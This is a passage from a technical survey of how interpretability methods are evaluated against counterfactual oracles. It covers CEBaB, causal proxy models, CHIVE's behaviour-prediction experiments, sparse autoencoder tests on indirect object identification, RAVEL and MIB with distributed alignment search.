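| Approximate counterfactual | Runs the model on another review with the wanted labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple regression from the four aspect labels to the model's output | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
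| INLP | Deletes the directions in the model's representation that reveal the aspect | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with each label | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | Trains another model whose representation lacks the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Measures how sensitive the output is to a direction for the aspect | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the prediction among the aspects | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
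| Random | Subtracts one random output from another | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the baseline is the best method for both direction and size, but their full scores are more mixed. INLP roughly ties with the baseline on direction, and S-Learner has the lowest L2 error on the five-star task for all four networks they tested. The baseline wins most clearly on a simplified task with only good and bad reviews, where its L2 error for BERT is 0.19 and the next best method's is 0.31.

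The baseline is strong partly because it runs the original network on another real review, so the predicted effects have realistic sizes. Abraham and colleagues suspect that a close connection to the original model matters, and they note that INLP has one too. The baseline's estimates are noisy, though, because every quirk of the other review affects them. S-Learner averages over many reviews, which probably explains its lower L2 error. TCAV's L2 error of 0.82 is almost the same as the baseline's even though its directions are no better than random, presumably because L2 error penalizes small wrong predictions less than large ones.

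The gap in the table is also partly due to differences in the information available to each method. The baseline and S-Learner both used the intended change and a classifier's predictions of all four aspect labels. TCAV and ConceptSHAP used neither, so they could not distinguish an edit that makes the description of the food negative from one that removes any mention of it. INLP and CausaLM can only simulate removing an aspect.

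### Training on the oracle's answers

None of those methods trained on edited reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did so in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, using 19,684 pairs of original and edited texts. Their causal proxy model is a second network trained to copy the first, including its responses to edits. In the simpler version, they append a special token such as "food becomes negative" to the original review and train the proxy to match the first network's output for the edited review. At test time, the proxy needs only the original review and the token.

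In the other version, they reserve part of the proxy's hidden state for each aspect. The proxy reads the original review, but the part reserved for food comes from its run on another review that describes bad food. They train the proxy to reproduce the first network's output for the edited review. Because the swapped part is the proxy's only source of information about the change, training pushes the information about food into it. Wu and colleagues report that both versions set new best results on CEBaB, even when they replaced the human edits with 74,574 pairs of borrowed reviews. A model can therefore learn from many noisy approximations, even though any one of them gives a poor estimate.

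CEBaB keeps all versions of a review in the same split of the data, so a proxy that matches the oracle on unseen reviews cannot have memorised the test pairs. The match shows that the effects of an edit can be predicted from the original review and the name of the change. It does not show that the original model has a separate place for food, because training created that place in the proxy. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy instead, since it predicts ratings about as well as the original model. The explanation would then be true of the model in use, but the original model would remain unexplained.

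Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, found that a much simpler model did about as well as the causal proxy model. They hid one of the four aspects from each method and measured the errors again. For BERT, the L2 error was 1.52 for the borrowed review, 1.10 for S-Learner, 0.98 for the causal proxy model and 0.99 for their method, a linear model with extra variables meant to stand in for the hidden aspect. They argue that hidden aspects bias the estimated effects of visible ones, which is true when the two occur together. But their extra variables are orthogonal to the visible aspects by construction, so adding them to a least-squares fit leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. Much of the gain over S-Learner probably comes from predicting each review's score more accurately, not from better estimates of the effects of food or service.

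Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, edited the internal representation without training on edited pairs. They took the vector that BERT produces for a text and trained a simple classifier to predict the rating from it. The classifier reads nothing else, so this vector is a complete cut. Replacing it with the vector for the edited review would reproduce the oracle exactly. Their method has to construct a substitute from the original vector x alone:

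x(new label) = x⊥ + W x⊥ + b

Here x⊥ is the part of x from which no linear predictor can recover the aspect's label. The method keeps that part and replaces the rest, which for three labels has only two dimensions. W and b come from a regression on texts that already have the new label, so the replacement is the expected value in such a text given x⊥.

With all three labels, the L2 error was 0.71, against 0.81 for borrowed reviews, and the size error was 0.41 against 0.49. The direction error was slightly higher, at 0.87 against 0.83. The L2 scores varied by 0.10 or more between training runs, so the improvement in L2 error is uncertain. Lemberger and Saillenfest describe their average effects as well aligned with the true ones. The match is fair for food, at 2.15 stars against 1.83, but for service the method gives 2.02 stars against a true effect of 1.36.

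They also tested the method on synthetic sentences in which a program could change a person's gender. When gender and mood were unrelated in the training data, the classifier gave the same mood for the constructed vector as for the edited sentence in 83% of cases. When gender and mood were correlated, agreement fell to 72%. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding bias, because classifiers trained on correlated data are the ones that most need checking.

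### Predicting what a chat model would have done

CEBaB covers four aspects that its designers chose in advance. CHIVE, the system behind *Would this change your answer?*, looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searches for its cause. CHIVE's developers worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In one case, the function randomNum(max, min) multiplied a random number by its first argument, rounded down and added the second. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30. When all the surrounding code was removed instead, the error rate was about 93%, so that code did not cause the mistake.

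CHIVE samples 30 responses to a prompt, and a Claude model looks for a surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. That model then writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new responses to each edited prompt, and another model answers the same question for every response. The oracle is the rate at which the behaviour occurs under each edit. CHIVE also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but its developers do not treat these explanations as ground truth.

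They turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between the thresholds is sensible because chance can easily move the difference between two samples of 30 by 10 points or more. After filtering, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained, about half of them true.

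A second AI model, the predictor, then judged how likely each claim was to be true. In the baseline condition it saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

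| Predictor's information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Changing the number of calls or the amount of text per call moved Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result also held without the filters and on a second target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

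The tools changed the predictor's answers for the worse about as often as for the better. In one case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. More generally, the descriptions mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them. Descriptions stated the causal link for only 3 of the 479 claims where the edit mattered.

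These tools have done better on models that researchers fine-tuned to hide a secret or an odd habit. In those models, the tools can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, where a strong reader can find it unaided. The null result is therefore weaker evidence about hidden motives than about everyday mistakes. In a post accompanying the paper, the researchers note that Anthropic uses similar tools to assess new models, and they advise treating causal claims from such readings as only suggestive.

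We can't compute a recovered fraction here, because nobody knows the best achievable score. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict without testing them. The researchers also barred the predictor from steering or patching the target model, because that would come close to running the experiment.

They then used the same data to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B came within 0.03 of Opus's score. To test whether Qwen was using its own internal states, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, on the same claims about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, and the reverse experiment gave the same result. This control is useful for any method that learns from oracle pairs. If an unrelated network does equally well after the same training, the pairs are enough to explain the result.

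*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also uses CHIVE for training data, with Qwen3.6-27B as the target and two separate sets of 2,000 prompts. As one precaution, a model describes each edit without knowing the outcome, so the wording cannot reveal the answer. CHIVE's own claims are written with the same precaution.

### When the edit changes too much

A real edit gives the model's true response to the new text, but the new text may differ in more ways than its label indicates. A random sample of pairs printed by Abraham and colleagues includes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first was meant to express a negative ambiance and the second to leave the ambiance unstated. The majority labels match both goals, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance alone. But the rating rises from 1 star to 5, and the average change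 for this kind of edit is 0.91. A method that correctly predicted a modest effect of ambiance would be marked wrong on this pair.

Even careful editors can edit the same review differently. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of edits made separately to the same review with the same goal. Most pairs differ by at most one star, which Abraham and colleagues consider minor, but one star is also about the average effect of changing the service from bad to good. When the model responds differently to the two edits, no method can have zero error on both, so part of the measured error comes from the oracle.

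CHIVE tries to remove such cases. A model flags edits that change several things at once, which eliminates about 10% of the claims. Another agent repeats each edit from its written description, and CHIVE keeps the claim only if the effect appears again. Roughly one claim in ten fails this test. Repeating the edit matters because the predictor is given only the description, and a description such as "change the athlete to a musician" fits many possible texts.

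*LIBERTy* (2026) avoids human editors by generating its texts from a fully specified causal model. A language model writes each text with its randomness switched off, so researchers can change one concept, hold the other causes fixed and generate a counterfactual that is exact for this artificial process. The language model may still phrase the rest of the text differently after the change, and the model being explained could respond to that phrasing. *LIBERTy* compares explanations of single predictions with individual effects, and general explanations with average effects.

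Even a perfect edit to the input does not show where in the network the cause lies. Opus predicted Gemma's behaviour as well from the conversation alone as with access to Gemma's activations, so good predictions do not require knowledge of the internal computation. According to CHIVE's report on the randomNum case, Gemma traces each step of the arithmetic correctly and then contradicts it when summarising the range. The experiment shows that the parameter names cause most of the errors, but not at which layers or token positions the names override the correct result. To find out, researchers would have to swap activations between the two versions of the prompt.

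## Unsupervised features judged against features built from known labels

To swap activations between two prompts, researchers have to decide which part of each activation to swap. A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of features, but no labels for what each one carries. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda tested how well such features can edit a model by comparing them with a dictionary built from known labels.

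### A sentence with two names

The test case is indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe the prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, who appears twice) and the order in which the two names first occur. The sentences come from fixed templates, so researchers can change one attribute without changing the other two. Every edit to the model's representation therefore has a true counterfactual prompt to compare it with.

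The model is GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its top prediction is the correct name, the indirect object, in about 91% of prompts, and it ranks the indirect object above the subject in about 99%. The figures differ because another word sometimes ranks above both names.

Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. In simplified form, some heads detect that John occurs twice, and others pass his name and position to the end of the sentence. There, "name mover" heads use this signal to attend to Mary instead of John and copy her name to the output. Makelov and his co-authors used this earlier work to choose which sites to edit and which attributes to label.

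### One vector for each attribute value

At each site, Makelov and colleagues approximated the activation for the example prompt as

a ≈ ā + u(indirect object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(order = indirect object first)

Here ā is the average activation over all prompts, and each u is a fixed vector. Every prompt with Mary as the indirect object gets the same Mary vector, at the same strength. Only three of the roughly 500 vectors in the dictionary are active at once.

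The simplest way to find the Mary vector is to average the activations for all prompts in which Mary is the indirect object and subtract ā. Makelov and colleagues used such averages, taken over 20,000 prompts, for their main results. For other tasks they recommend least squares, which chooses all the vectors together to minimise the total squared error of the reconstructions. Let C be a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per attribute value, with a 1 where the prompt has that value and a 0 elsewhere. Let A hold the activations, one per row, after subtracting ā. The rows of the solution U are the dictionary's vectors:

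U = (CᵀC)⁺CᵀA

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which is needed because the columns for each attribute add up to a column of ones, so an ordinary inverse does not exist. In this solution, the vector for each attribute value is the average, over prompts with that value, of what remains after subtracting the other attributes' vectors.

Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently, but they fail when labels overlap. Suppose an activation is a single number, +1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for the other, and a researcher labels this distinction twice under different names. Averaging gives each label a value of ±1, so the reconstruction is ±2. Least squares splits the ±1 between the two labels. When the attributes are independent, labels for something absent from the activation do little harm under either method.

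To change Mary to Mike, the edit swaps one vector for another:

a − u(indirect object = Mary) + u(indirect object = Mike)

This requires only the labels and the dictionary. Nobody has to run the model on the sentence about Mike.

### Checking the edit against real activations

The reference for this edit is the original run patched with the model's activations on "When Mike and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Edit accuracy is the share of prompts for which the edited run and the patched run predict the same next token. Real counterfactual activations score 100% by definition because they produce the reference run itself, even though the edited heads are not a complete cut.

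For edits to the order of the names, it matters that the reference is the patched run and not the correct name. Reversing the names in the whole prompt would not change the answer. But reversing the order in only some heads gives them information that conflicts with the rest of the network. This makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, "John", and a faithful edit has to reproduce that error.

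Patching one head often has too little effect to change the predicted word, in which case an edit that does nothing also gets a perfect score. Makelov and colleagues therefore edited groups of heads with similar roles together. They computed all the edited activations in advance and inserted them in one pass, because editing an early head changes the input to later heads, and applying the same edit again in those heads can be wrong. They saw this problem with name mover heads in layers 9 and 10.

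The supervised edits to the indirect object and the order matched the patched run on more than 80% of prompts for every group of heads tested. Edits to the subject were harder to judge because the unedited model often matched the patched run already.

### How far the sparse autoencoders fell short

An SAE has no feature labelled "Mary is the indirect object", so Makelov and colleagues used a search to choose which features to exchange. For each prompt, the search removes some of the features active in the original activation a and adds some of those active in the counterfactual activation a′. It tries to minimise

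‖a − removed features + added features − a′‖

while changing no more than a fixed number of features. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so they used a greedy algorithm, which adds or removes one feature at a time.

The search gives the SAE an advantage because it uses the counterfactual activation, which the supervised edit does not. A high score therefore shows that the dictionary contains suitable features, but a researcher without the counterfactual might not be able to find them. A stricter version selects features by how closely their activity tracks the attribute value across prompts, but it still takes the strengths of the added features from the counterfactual activation.

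The test would be trivial if an edit could change any number of features, because removing every active feature and adding all those from the counterfactual prompt would come close to swapping the full state. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the SAE's reconstruction each edit removed. They gave each active feature a weight, with the weights summing to 1. An edit that removes features with a total weight near 1 has replaced almost all of the SAE's reconstruction at that site.

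In the paper's first version, from May 2024, edits using SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order but had only a small effect on the indirect object, even when the search could change six features. The supervised edit changes two features, removing one and adding another. The most successful SAE edits also removed more weight than the supervised ones.

SAEs trained on general web text did worse than SAEs trained on the task's prompts. Edits made with them often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and some edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task's prompts with the dictionary directions fixed at random values. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, but about as well as the web-text SAEs. This is a poor result for the web-text SAEs, even though training on the task's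 prompts may have helped the random dictionaries.

### Better training closed most of the gap

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A month later, in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) called their first comparison unfair to SAEs because they had trained the SAEs in a basic way and selected them using general measures such as sparsity. In the follow-up, they improved the training and tried four sparsity penalties at each site, saving 14 checkpoints for each.

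They also tested gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it activates. When edits changed only two features, as supervised edits do, gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary's accuracy but removed more of the reconstruction. SAEs with the older design were still much less accurate.

Top-k SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation, did better still in most comparisons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda set k to 3 because their dictionary describes each prompt with three attributes. The revised version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, published at ICLR 2025, describes both gated and top-k SAEs as competitive with the supervised features.

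Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained the gated SAEs without labels but used the oracle to select them. For each site, they picked the penalty and checkpoint whose edits came closest to the real counterfactual activations. Someone without those activations could not make that choice. The top-k result is less open to this objection because they fixed k in advance and used the SAEs from the last epoch of training.

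The match also depends on the training data. In the revised paper, only some of the SAEs trained on the task's prompts work about as well for editing as the supervised dictionary. Researchers who want to explain a model's general behaviour usually need SAEs trained on ordinary text, and the early result for those was much worse.

The gated SAEs' features produced better edits than the older SAEs' features, even though they were slightly less similar in direction to the supervised vectors. Similarity to the supervised vectors is therefore a poor substitute for testing the edits. The SAEs may also have found structure that the three labels miss.

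### When the labels may not match the model's own variables

The supervised dictionary is a sensible reference only if the indirect object, the subject and the order are close to the variables the model uses. Makelov and colleagues tried other labels. Labelling the first, second and third name in the sentence seems just as natural, but it gave poor approximations. Labelling each name together with its position worked about as well as the original scheme, and simple algebra explains why. The new vector for a name can absorb half of the order vector:

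u(indirect object = Mary, first) = u(indirect object = Mary) + ½ u(order = indirect object first)

If the other half is added to John's vector, the sum is unchanged. The two dictionaries can then reconstruct every activation identically, so reconstruction alone cannot show which description is right. However, changing the order takes one exchange in the original dictionary and two in the new one.

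Better evidence for the original labels comes from an analysis of attention in one of the name mover heads. The head's attention to a position depends on the dot product of two vectors, a query from the end of the sentence and a key from that position. Makelov and colleagues replaced both with sums of supervised features, which split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Most contributions were close to zero. The exceptions paired subject with subject and order with order, as Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit would predict. Pairing the indirect object with itself also gave a negative contribution, which suggests that this head suppresses both names and distinguishes them only by order. The researchers had not fitted the vectors to produce this pattern.

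An SAE can divide the information in a reasonable way that differs from the labels. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that stores a name as a large vector for its typical gender plus a small correction for the individual name. Changing Mary to Susan would then take one exchange, while changing Mary to Mike would take two. A test that allowed only one exchange would penalise this dictionary even if it described the model perfectly. Comparing the directions of SAE features with those of supervised vectors could also mislead, because the small correction might point in a very different direction from the supervised vector for the whole name.

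Makelov and colleagues' SAEs seemed closest to an arrangement in which each feature stands for a small group of names and several overlapping groups together identify one. No single feature then matches a name well, but editing a few together can still change the name. The researchers designed the editing test for such cases, so its search ignores what features mean and can choose different ones for each prompt. They concede that a subjective choice of attributes still risks "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". Their search reduces this risk, but a person still chooses which attributes to edit and how many changes to allow.

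SAE training may even reward some differences from the labels. The order has only two values, yet the SAEs trained on the task often split it into ten or more features for one head, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with two clusters of random points. An SAE with 1,000 features reached a lower training loss than the obvious dictionary with one feature per cluster, at every sparsity penalty they tried. Their estimates suggest that more data would not remove this advantage.

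SAEs also missed most subject names, a failure that is harder to excuse because the model uses them. The queries of the same name mover head carry both the subject and the indirect object, and deleting either changes the margin between them by about 0.5. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs found a feature for almost every indirect object but for at most 22 subjects, out of the 216 names in the data. The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. As Makelov and colleagues subtracted more of the indirect object vectors from the activations before training, the SAEs found more subjects. The SAEs had apparently missed the subjects because the indirect objects were represented slightly more strongly at the same site. This would have been hard to notice without the labelled dictionary.

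### Extending the comparison to larger models

The indirect object task depends on an unusually detailed map of one small model. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tried to remove that dependence by finding the relevant sites automatically. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimate how the output would change if a connection between two components carried its value from the other prompt. Testing every connection would take too many runs, so they approximate each effect from gradients:

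effect ≈ (e′ − e) · ½(g + g′)

Here e and e′ are the connection's values in the original and counterfactual runs, and g and g′ are the gradients of the output measure in those runs. For each attribute, they average the estimates over many pairs and keep the connections with the largest scores, treating positive and negative effects separately. This selection favours sites where the attribute makes a large difference, so the recovered fractions are less likely to have tiny denominators. The approximation can be inaccurate when the output does not change smoothly between the two values.

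Venhoff and colleagues also let the strength of each supervised vector vary. A name is either Mary or it isn't, but properties such as sentiment come in degrees. If the columns of V are the vectors for a prompt's labels, the strengths that best fit its activation a are

λ = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀa

In their formula, a is the raw activation, but the error the formula is meant to minimise also includes the average. The labels still determine which vectors to use, and the activation now determines how much of each.

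The other obstacle is the amount of training required. Makelov and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the queries, keys, values and outputs of many heads, which would be impractical in a large model. Venhoff and colleagues instead use SAEs trained on the residual stream to reconstruct the outputs of individual heads. They reason that the residual stream is a sum of all earlier outputs, so an SAE that reconstructs it well must also capture any important direction a head writes there. The missing subjects in the earlier study are a reason for caution, since a head's contribution may be small compared with the rest of the stream.

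Tests of the method covered Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The largest has about two billion parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about the largest current models. The method automates only the search for sites. Someone still has to choose a set of attributes to describe each task, and an unsuitable set would produce an unsuitable oracle whatever the model's size.

### Word-linked directions compared with label-built ones

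Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) makes a related comparison in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Researchers find the direction for "spider" by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, and averaging the result over 1,000 unlabeled prompts.

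The model normally completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". To test whether such directions have a special role, they built another representation of the unspoken concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations for prompts that imply the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. Makelov and colleagues computed their mean vectors the same way.

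The researchers then split each label-built vector into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, which typically explained 10–15% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They swapped each part between concepts in 90 prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step and counted how often the model's top answer became the one that fits the new concept.

In a similar experiment, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. They built the reference vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about {concept}" and counted how often the swapped-in item reached the model's top five outputs. They scaled all the changes in this experiment to the same size.

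| What the researchers swapped | Unspoken step: new answer ranked first | Naming an item: new item in top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% | 88% |
| Part of the label-built vector made from J-lens directions | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder of the label-built vector | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% | 0% |

The J-lens directions beat the label-built part by 29 points at naming an item, but they do not necessarily contain more information about it. The method that builds them favours directions that make the model produce a given word, and the test measures whether that word rises in the model's output. In the other experiment, the swapped concept is not the answer, so this advantage should matter less, and the two scores are almost equal.

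Even there, the near tie of 60% and 61% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had already reduced that reference to the part that J-lens directions can express. The remainder still changed 28% of the answers. Most of that effect disappeared when they held the J-lens coordinates fixed, which suggests that later layers turn much of the remainder into a form that J-lens directions can express. But at the layers where the researchers made the swap, those directions missed some of the information about the concept that could change the answer.

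## Benchmarks in which replacing the whole state changes too much

A language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". If researchers want to find where the model stores the continent, they can replace its representation of Paris with its representation of Tokyo, which should change the answer to "Asia". But the same swap should also change "France" to "Japan" in prompts about the country, and "French" to "Japanese" in prompts about the language. The Tokyo activation is genuine, but it is not an oracle replacement for the continent because it also changes the city's other attributes.

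A proper oracle replacement would have to come from a city exactly like Paris except that it is in Asia, and no such city exists. Researchers can still specify the outputs a correct edit should produce, "Asia" for the continent and "France" for the country, and score every method against them, including the full-state swap.

### Two scores for one edit

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from cases like this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. For each attribute, a method has to find a part of the activation whose replacement changes that attribute and no other. Researchers make the replacement in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. The new value comes from a prompt about another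 entity. This prompt may be an ordinary sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city".

The benchmark combines two accuracies:

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute on which the edited model gives the new entity's value

Iso = share of prompts about the other attributes on which it still gives the original entity's value

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

A full-state swap that carried over everything about Tokyo would score 100% on Cause and near 0% on Iso, for a Disentangle score of about 50%. In Llama2-7B, the actual Disentangle score was 40.5% on entities not used to train the methods. Because Iso can't be negative, Cause was at most 81% on average, so the swap also failed to make some of the intended changes. Some of the information about the entity had presumably reached the answer through other token positions.

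An edit that does nothing would get a higher Disentangle score than the full-state swap, which gets 40.5%. Huang and colleagues kept only entities and prompts that the model handles well, and it answers about 95% of them correctly. Doing nothing would therefore give an Iso of about 95%, a Cause near 0% and a Disentangle score of about 48%. If the full-state swap serves as the oracle, the recovered fraction is useless because its denominator, 40.5 minus 48, is negative. A method that improved on the unedited model would then get a negative score.

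### How distributed alignment search finds its directions

Swapping individual neurons, the coordinates of the activation vector, often can't isolate an attribute either. Suppose a model has two neurons and stores the continent as their sum and the language as their difference. Paris is (2, 0), with a sum of 2 and a difference of 2. Tokyo is (1, 5), with a sum of 6 and a difference of −4. Changing only Paris's continent to Tokyo's should give a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which is the state (4, 2). Replacing Paris's first neuron with Tokyo's gives (1, 0), and replacing the second gives (2, 5). Both edits change the sum and the difference to values that match neither city.

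Rotating the axes by 45 degrees solves the problem. One new axis represents the sum and the other represents the difference, so swapping the value along the sum axis doesn't change the difference. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for such a rotation in the thousands of dimensions of a real activation.

To train the rotation, researchers run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt and record the activations h and h′ at the chosen site. They multiply both by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates them into new coordinates. They replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotate the result back and let the model finish its computation. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output after this edit and the expected answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation over many pairs of prompts while the model's own weights stay fixed.

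Only the k swapped directions affect the edit, so in practice researchers learn just those. If they are the orthonormal rows of a matrix W, the edit is the usual subspace swap with P = WᵀW. Researchers choose k in advance. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of Llama2-7B's 4,096 dimensions and kept the value that worked best on a separate set of examples.

The original DAS loss rewards the wanted change and has no penalty for side effects. In Llama2-7B, swapping the subspace it found for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a multi-task version, which adds a second term to the loss:

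loss = loss(target attribute changes) + average loss(other attributes stay the same)

The table compares these methods with a sparse autoencoder and with a learned mask that selects individual neurons to swap. The first two columns of figures are averages over all five entity types, and the last two are for unseen cities only.

| Method | Disentangle, unseen entities | Disentangle, unseen prompts | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
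|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-state swap | 40.5% | 39.5% | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% | 23.7% | 81.9% |
| Masked neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 52.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% | 57.1% | 89.8% |

The sparse autoencoder scores eight points higher than the full-state swap, but no higher than making no edit. On cities, its edits preserve the other attributes mainly because they change so little. Multi-task DAS scores 16 points lower than ordinary DAS on Cause and 38 points higher on Iso.

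An average of two accuracies can also hide a low score on one of them. On unseen verbs, multi-task DAS has a Disentangle score of 49.5%, the average of an Iso of 90.2% and a Cause of 8.8%. Attributes such as the past tense have a different value for nearly every verb, so directions learned from some verbs probably don't work for others.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on this benchmark. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest that such attributes may be inseparable in the model itself. If a model derives the continent from the country, for instance, no edit at that stage can change the country and keep the continent.

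### Expected outputs from a high-level model

The same approach works for the steps of a calculation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures agreement with a hypothesised algorithm, as in the earlier example of the four shapes. The expected output of an edit is the algorithm's output on the base input when one variable is set to the value it takes on another input.

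For two-digit addition, the hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary and then adds the tens digits. Suppose the base input is 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1, and the source is 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the output from 42 to 32. Swapping the full state late in the network would instead give 77, the source's answer.

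The multiple-choice task asks about the colour of an object described in the prompt. The hypothesis is that the network first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct option is the fourth of A to D in the base question and the second of W to Z in the source question. An edit that transfers only the position should give B, the second letter in the base question, while one that transfers the final letter should give X.

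MIB's "Full Vector" baseline replaces the entire residual stream vector at one token position. DAS learns a subspace of that vector. Of the other two methods in the table, one learns a mask over neurons and the other learns a mask over the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders. The table gives the accuracy for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

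| Method | Multiple choice: letter | Multiple choice: position | City's continent | City's country | Addition: carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 100% (77%) | 68% (46%) | 62% (53%) | 53% (47%) | 45% (35%) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% (80%) | 65% (58%) | 72% (64%) | 57% (50%) | 55% (38%) |
| Masked neurons | 100% (86%) | 73% (66%) | 80% (68%) | 59% (53%) | 58% (47%) |
| DAS | 100% (94%) | 91% (77%) | 83% (75%) | 64% (58%) | 65% (54%) |

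The full vector scores 100% on the letter when it is swapped at the last token after the last layer. The complete-cut argument applies there, so the swap reproduces the source run's answer. Mueller and colleagues removed all examples the model got wrong, so this answer is always the one the algorithm expects. No other method can beat the full vector at that layer, but DAS ties with it. The full vector does worse at other layers, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to information about the letter being mixed with information about the position.

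For the position of the correct answer, DAS beats a full-vector swap by 23 points at the best layer. Late in the network, a full-vector swap transfers the source's letter, which is the expected answer only if the two questions use the same letters. The benchmark averages over pairs that differ in the correct position, in the letters or in both, so a late swap should succeed only on pairs that differ only in position. To succeed on all three kinds, an edit has to transfer the position but keep the base question's letters. DAS did this with 16 of the 4,096 dimensions.

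DAS can legitimately beat a full-state swap by not copying source information that would spoil the answer. It takes its new values from the same source activation, so at that site it has no extra information about the position. This kind of gain should appear when part of the output has to stay the same. If a subspace swap also produced the wanted change more often than the full-state swap when nothing had to stay the same, that would need another explanation, such as an edit that activates a normally unused pathway.

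The city attributes come from RAVEL. Half of the prompts ask about an attribute that the edit should not change, so making no edit would score about 50%. Relative to that baseline, DAS gains 33 points on the continent and the sparse autoencoder gains 22. Replacing the full vector gains only 12 points at its best layer and 3 on average. On the country, even DAS gains only 14 points.

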